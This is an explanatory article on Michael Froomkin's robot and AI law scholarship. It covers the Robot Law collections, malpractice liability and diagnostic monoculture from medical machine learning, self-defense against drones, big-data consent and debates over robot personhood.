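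Froomkin, Calo and Kerr edited *Robot Law* (2016), a 424-page collection drawn largely from the first four We Robot conferences. They released it at the conference that April. In *Just Got My Advance Copy of 'Robot Law'!*, Froomkin stressed that it was "not a book just by some law profs" and that he hoped it would keep people from different fields talking to one another. The book begins with Richards and Smart's paper, then covers legal responsibility, the social meaning of robots, policing and war.

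*Robot Law*, a review of the collection (Sousa e Silva, 2016), described two chapters whose authors disagreed about liability for accidents. F. Patrick Hubbard argued that existing American liability law was fair and efficient and needed no fundamental change, even if manufacturers would end up paying more often as machines took over jobs such as driving. Curtis Karnow saw a deeper problem, because courts usually ask whether a defendant could have foreseen the harm, and that is hard to answer about a robot that teaches itself how to act. He suggested giving such robots some common sense so that people could predict them better.

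*Robot Law: Volume II* appeared in May 2025. Kerr had died in 2019, and Kristen Thomasen, a Canadian law professor and contributor to the first volume, joined Froomkin and Calo as an editor. Holohan (2025), in *Robot Law*, explained that the first book dealt more with foundational questions, while the second looks at robots that are now part of daily life and can sometimes act without direct human decisions. Unlike the first volume, the second has no separate part on war. Its four parts cover bias and neutrality, manipulation, responsibility and enforcement, and individual rights such as privacy and creative expression.

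### Can the law arrive too early?

Froomkin's case for starting early runs into a problem that the British scholar David Collingridge described in 1980. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, it has become hard to change. Acting early therefore has drawbacks too, though Froomkin stressed those of waiting. Interconnects' *The Collingridge Dilemma and Current Policy on Robots* gives an example from state laws on delivery robots. Some covered only wheeled robots, so they did not apply to Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot.

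Calo had proposed that lawyers identify the "essential qualities" of robots and then ask what problems those qualities raise, as earlier scholars had done with the internet. The law professor Jack Balkin drew a different lesson from internet law in *The Path of Robotics Law*. He argued that which features of a technology matter depends on how people use it, and because that use keeps changing, a feature that seems essential at the start may not stay important for long.

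The history of We Robot gives Balkin some support. In 2012 the organizers emphasized machines that could physically hurt people. By 2019, according to net.wars, participants saw less immediate danger in robots than in AI, which one of them called a "pile of math that does some stuff". This criticism applies less to Froomkin than to some others, because he already counted a program that trades stocks as a robot.

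At first he wanted people to start discussing robots early, but not to write rules early. He told the Miami New Times in 2012 that it was "far too early" for the conference to produce answers. Four years later he told GE that without rules, robots would create "a very target-rich environment for litigators". But the rules he had in mind mostly settled who would pay for an accident, so that the responsible party could buy insurance and design more carefully. Such a rule can work equally well for robots with wheels and robots with legs, so it is less likely to go out of date than a rule about how to build a robot.

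A more basic objection is that robots do not need their own field of law. Judge Frank Easterbrook made this argument about the internet in 1996, when he compared cyberlaw to a course on "the law of the horse". Many cases involve horses, he argued, but a student learns more from studying the general law of property, contracts and accidents. Hubbard's chapter suggests that the same may be true of robots, and Calo found that American courts had been deciding disputes about them for half a century. But in Robohub's *What the past of robotics law says about its future* (2016), Calo wrote that he still expected robots to raise as many legal puzzles as the internet had.

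Easterbrook's objection is stronger against a separate body of robot law than against a conference. Even if a court can decide a robot case with ordinary accident law, the judge still has to understand what the machine did and how much control its operator had, and lawyers are unlikely to learn that from one another.

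## What has he argued about robots and AI?

Froomkin wrote his most detailed work on AI, *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (2019), with Ian Kerr, his We Robot co-founder, and Joelle Pineau, a computer scientist at McGill University. They argued that malpractice law could push doctors out of diagnosis, and that some medical mistakes might then go unnoticed. The second *Robot Law* volume (2025) reprinted the article.

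The article is about machine learning (ML), software that finds patterns in data and uses them to make predictions, such as a diagnosis. The three assumed that an ML system would someday beat doctors in at least one specialty, for example by missing fewer tumors without raising more false alarms. They had some evidence from a 2018 study, in which a system found 95 percent of melanomas while 58 dermatologists found 86.6 percent on average. But they warned about hype. IBM advertised that Watson for Oncology agreed with cancer doctors 99 percent of the time, although the program largely repeated what a committee of doctors at one hospital had said they would do.

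### Why the law would require the machine

A doctor commits malpractice when treatment that falls below the standard of care, the level of skill and caution the law requires, harms a patient. That standard can rise as technology improves. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand ruled that a tugboat owner was negligent for sailing without a working radio that could receive storm warnings. Tugboats did not generally carry radios, but Hand wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices.

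Doctors long had more protection than tugboat owners because they could defend themselves by showing that they did what other doctors did, and courts often compared them only with doctors in similar towns. Those defenses have weakened, and by 2009 almost half the states instead asked whether a doctor had acted reasonably. Courts can also come to expect doctors to use a new technology quickly. In 1910 a Washington court still treated x-rays as an extra precaution, but by 1928 an Oregon court accepted that failing to take one could be evidence of negligence.

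Froomkin and his co-authors expected machine learning to spread easily because a hospital can send a scan to a computer anywhere and get a diagnosis back. Unless the price was very high, a hospital would have little excuse for refusing a more accurate service.

At first, a doctor and a machine might do better together than either alone, since they make different mistakes. One system learned from hospital records that pneumonia patients with asthma were unlikely to die, and so could be treated at home. These patients had survived because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care, and a doctor would catch the system's error.

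If the machine later does as well alone, though, a doctor who overrules it takes a serious legal risk. If the patient is harmed, the patient's lawyer can point out that the machine is usually more accurate than the doctor. A doctor who follows the machine's plausible but mistaken advice has met the standard of care. So the law would encourage doctors to defer to the machine even when they have good reason to disagree.

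Hospitals would also be paying for both the machine and the doctor. They could save money by giving each doctor more cases to check, but doctors would then have less time for each case and still take the blame for errors, another example of Elish's moral crumple zone.

### An error the data cannot show

As hospitals needed fewer diagnosticians, students would choose other specialties and teaching hospitals would train fewer experts. This matters because ML systems usually learn from examples that experts have labeled. If someone invented a sharper scanner, an experienced radiologist could probably read its images right away, but an ML system would need thousands of newly labeled ones, and few experts might be left to label them.

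Diagnoses from an old system can sometimes be used to train a new one. For example, if a clinic photographs the same mole with an old camera and a new one, the old system's diagnosis can serve as the label for the new picture. Doing this with CT scans would expose many patients to extra radiation, because each would have to be scanned twice.

Froomkin and his co-authors called the result a diagnostic monoculture, in which a specialty relies on one mechanized way of diagnosing and its errors become hard to notice. They thought the danger would be greater if ML also chose the treatment. They pointed out that if a system always recommends a drug for a certain cancer, its database will never show whether radiation would have worked better.

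An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. In the original records, the drug helps 60 patients in 100 and radiation helps 55, so the system recommends the drug to everyone. Radiation equipment then improves until it would help 70 in 100. Over the next few years, 10,000 patients take the drug and 6,000 recover, as the system predicted. The system appears to be working, but 1,000 more people would have recovered with radiation. Retraining on the new records cannot reveal this, because they contain no radiation patients.

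A clinical trial could still reveal the mistake, but somebody would first have to suspect that radiation had become the better choice. Human doctors can also get stuck on an inferior treatment. The article claimed only that a closed loop might let quality slip or stop it from improving, and that nobody could be confident of noticing.

### The least bad remedy

The three considered about a dozen remedies and found problems with all of them. ML companies might employ their own experts to label data, but years could pass between generations of scanners, and the experts would need a way to stay in practice. Hospitals could treat a control group without ML, but those patients would knowingly receive worse care.

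Several competing systems could check one another, as weather forecasters combine different hurricane models. But a new competitor would need patient data that established companies want to keep for themselves, so the law might have to make those companies share it. A tax on machine learning could pay for a small reserve of radiologists to monitor the machines and label new images. The authors preferred this idea, though they saw no good way to decide how many radiologists to keep.

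They also considered changing malpractice law. If doctors faced no liability for ignoring ML, patients would lose the benefit of better diagnoses, and hospitals would still want to cut costs. A narrower rule would protect doctors who overruled the machine unless they were grossly negligent, but it might encourage them to overrule it too often.

They chose a standard of care that requires both ML and meaningful review by a doctor. Courts would decide case by case what counted as meaningful. A doctor who overruled the machine would have to defend the decision on the facts, but disagreeing with it would not in itself be negligent.

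This would be expensive, and the authors admitted that some patients might be unable to afford care they would otherwise have received. They also admitted that their proposal had a "whiff of the Luddite" and would probably not be a permanent solution. Another weakness is that the doctor's review helps to train the machine mainly when she correctly overrules it, which will happen less often as the machine improves.

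### Does the argument hold up?

The economist Brad DeLong, who had written with Froomkin about digital markets, was not sure there was a problem. In a comment on the draft that Equitable Growth (2018) published, he argued that doctors have to stay involved because they later judge whether a diagnosis was correct. He thought the danger was "far down the road", when programs would recommend treatments without being able to explain why.

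The article likewise described machine-chosen treatment as further off. But DeLong's answer works less well for radiology, where the check on a diagnosis is often another radiologist's opinion and a missed tumor may take years to show up. His answer also assumes that enough experts will remain to do the checking.

The assumption that machines would outperform doctors looks stronger now. Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, cites a Microsoft system that correctly diagnosed up to 85 percent of a set of difficult published cases, more than four times the rate of experienced doctors. The doctors had to work without colleagues or reference books, so the comparison exaggerates the gap. In a 2024 trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues, doctors scored 76 percent on written cases with a chatbot's help and 74 percent without it, while the chatbot alone scored 92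 percent. If that pattern holds with real patients, requiring a doctor's review could lead to more deaths as well as higher costs.

Breast cancer screening gives a more encouraging example of how doctors can stay involved without eliminating the savings from AI. In a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, radiologists who used AI found 29 percent more cancers and did 44 percent less screen reading.

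Early evidence also suggests that doctors can lose skills after they start using AI. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find precancerous growths during colonoscopies. In 2025 they reported that doctors working without the AI found growths in 22.4 percent of patients, down from 28.4 percent before the clinics introduced it. The study was not randomized, so something else may explain part of the drop. But the finding raises doubts about the article's remedy, because these doctors were still performing every examination themselves.

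The predicted job losses have not happened so far. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that medical schools should stop training radiologists, a remark the article quoted as an extreme view. The New York Times reported in 2025 that the Mayo Clinic's radiology staff had grown by 55 percent since then.

Berz disputes the first legal step, arguing that under English law, AI's better average results do not by themselves oblige a doctor to use it. The duty arises only if a responsible institution has endorsed the system and the doctor has enough information to judge its answers. Good average results can also hide poor results for a minority group.

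This disagreement comes partly from differences between the two legal systems. English courts still give considerable weight to what a responsible body of doctors would accept, though they can reject an illogical opinion. Berz's argument may also only delay the duty, since a health service could meet her conditions by endorsing a superior system and explaining it well.

### When may someone disable a drone?

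Before Froomkin wrote about AI in medicine, he and Colangelo wrote *Self-Defense Against Robots and Drones* (2015). They took it as mostly obvious that people may use force against a machine that physically attacks them, and concentrated on trespassing robots and drones that might be spying.

Self-defense here is a legal defense against having to pay for breaking someone else's property. As Froomkin explained to GE, the person must quickly compare the drone's value with the harm it might do, and may damage it only if the two are roughly similar. Oddly, this means that "the fancier the drone looks, the less right you have to damage it".

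The comparison is especially hard when the harm is a loss of privacy, because someone on the ground can't tell whether the drone is filming. Froomkin and his co-author Zak Colangelo wanted people to have fairly broad rights to protect their privacy, since a court could not act in time. They also wanted to reduce the guesswork, so their 2014 draft, described in University of Miami School of Law's *A. Michael Froomkin and Zak Colangelo on “Self-Defense Against Robots”*, proposed banning armed robots and requiring robots to give clearer notice of what they can do. In a guest post on The Volokh Conspiracy, they argued that marking robots this way would calm many people's fear of being spied on.

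When a California man had his son shoot down a neighbor's drone, a small claims court held that this was unreasonable whether or not the drone was over the man's land. Froomkin thought the location mattered, though he agreed that the shooter should pay if the drone had not been over the man's land. Someone who relied on his argument to shoot down a drone could still be prosecuted, because damaging an aircraft is a federal crime and American regulators count drones as aircraft.

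In *Drone Debate*, Froomkin argued that drones should not fly over private property without the occupant's consent, partly because routine flights could weaken Fourth Amendment protections. Ryan Calo disagreed, arguing that allowing the flights would encourage innovation.

### Agreeing to the unknown

In *Big Data*, a summary of an article published in 2019, Froomkin (2018) argued that large-scale data analysis makes true informed consent impossible. A researcher who asks for consent must at least know what she is asking for. But one purpose of big data is to find unexpected patterns, so neither she nor the patient can know how she will eventually use the records. This problem goes beyond privacy myopia, because even a patient who thought carefully about the whole profile could not foresee those uses.

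His immediate target was a revision of the Common Rule, the federal regulation on research with human subjects. The revision took effect in January 2019. The old rule required informed consent before researchers collected identifiable health information, and Froomkin considered it a model for other fields. The revised rule allowed researchers to store and reuse tissue samples after removing the patients' names. Froomkin objected that the samples still contain DNA, which might identify the patients again.

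Defenders of the change replied that "data saves lives". Froomkin could accept this and still object, because he also worried that a weaker medical rule would lower standards elsewhere. Still, his own work on medical AI shows how difficult the choice is. Making companies share patient records could help prevent a diagnostic monoculture, but the records would also be used in more ways that patients never foresaw.

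### Should a robot have rights?

Legal personhood is the ability to hold legal rights and duties, which people and corporations have but machines do not. In *On Robot & AI Personhood*, a 2022 blog post that became part of his 2023 chapter "Issues in Robot Law and Policy", Froomkin wrote that the law treats every robot as property. He thought self-aware machines were unlikely in the coming decades without an unforeseen breakthrough. He dismissed Saudi Arabia's 2017 grant of citizenship to a robot called Sophia as a publicity stunt.

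He saw two possible reasons to give robots some legal protection anyway. The first is that pretending they are people might be useful. The law treats a corporation as a person, though it isn't alive, so that it can sign contracts and its owners' liability is limited. Froomkin did not yet see a similar benefit for robots. A company could own any robot that needed to do business, and he thought the law needed to make clearer who is responsible for the harm robots do.

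He found the second reason more plausible. People tend to treat lifelike robots as if they were alive, so someone who gets used to beating a robot dog might become more willing to beat a real one. Froomkin thought that if research confirmed this, it would be a strong reason to ban some kinds of robot abuse. The ban could apply even to the robot's owner, and in that limited sense the robot would have a right.

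He repeated both reasons in *Robot Law II is Now Available!* (2025), where he also recommended a chapter by Abeba Birhane and Jelle van Dijk that rejects robot rights in favor of human welfare. He wrote that "we can cross that bridge" if someone builds an AI that really seems sentient.

Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues argued against that kind of waiting in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024). They saw a realistic possibility that some AI systems would be conscious in the near future, though they did not claim that any already were, and they urged companies to start assessing their systems and preparing policies. Froomkin had similarly argued for discussing robots before their designs were settled. He may reasonably consider sentience too remote to deserve the same attention, but he does not argue for that in detail in the 2025 post.

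A paper on companies run by AI bears more directly on his first reason and supports his worry about accountability. In the paper, presented in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026), Claudio Zucca warns that an owner could cheaply split a business among many AI entities, each with too little money to pay for the harm it causes. If they all ran on the same model, one defect could make them all fail at once.

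Giving an AI a job in a company is different from making it a legal person. In *Bots as Corporate Directors?*, Heminway (2026) praised Zhaoyi Li's argument that an AI could effectively take on a decision-making role in corporate governance. The review appeared in Jotwell, Froomkin's journal. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, still requires directors to be human. Froomkin's law school has also taken up the subject, with a roundtable on AI-run companies that Beiley (2026) described in October.

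### What he teaches

Froomkin's course, AI Law & Policy, covers many of the same questions. Students discuss who is responsible when an AI discriminates, who should pay for accidents involving self-driving cars, and whether malpractice law is ready for AI doctors. They also consider whether machines should have rights and whether AI-controlled robots should carry lethal weapons. Much of this law does not exist yet, so he tells students they may have to borrow or invent it, and compares the work to acrobatics without a net.

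His published list of writings includes no work devoted to extreme risks from AI or to people losing control of it.
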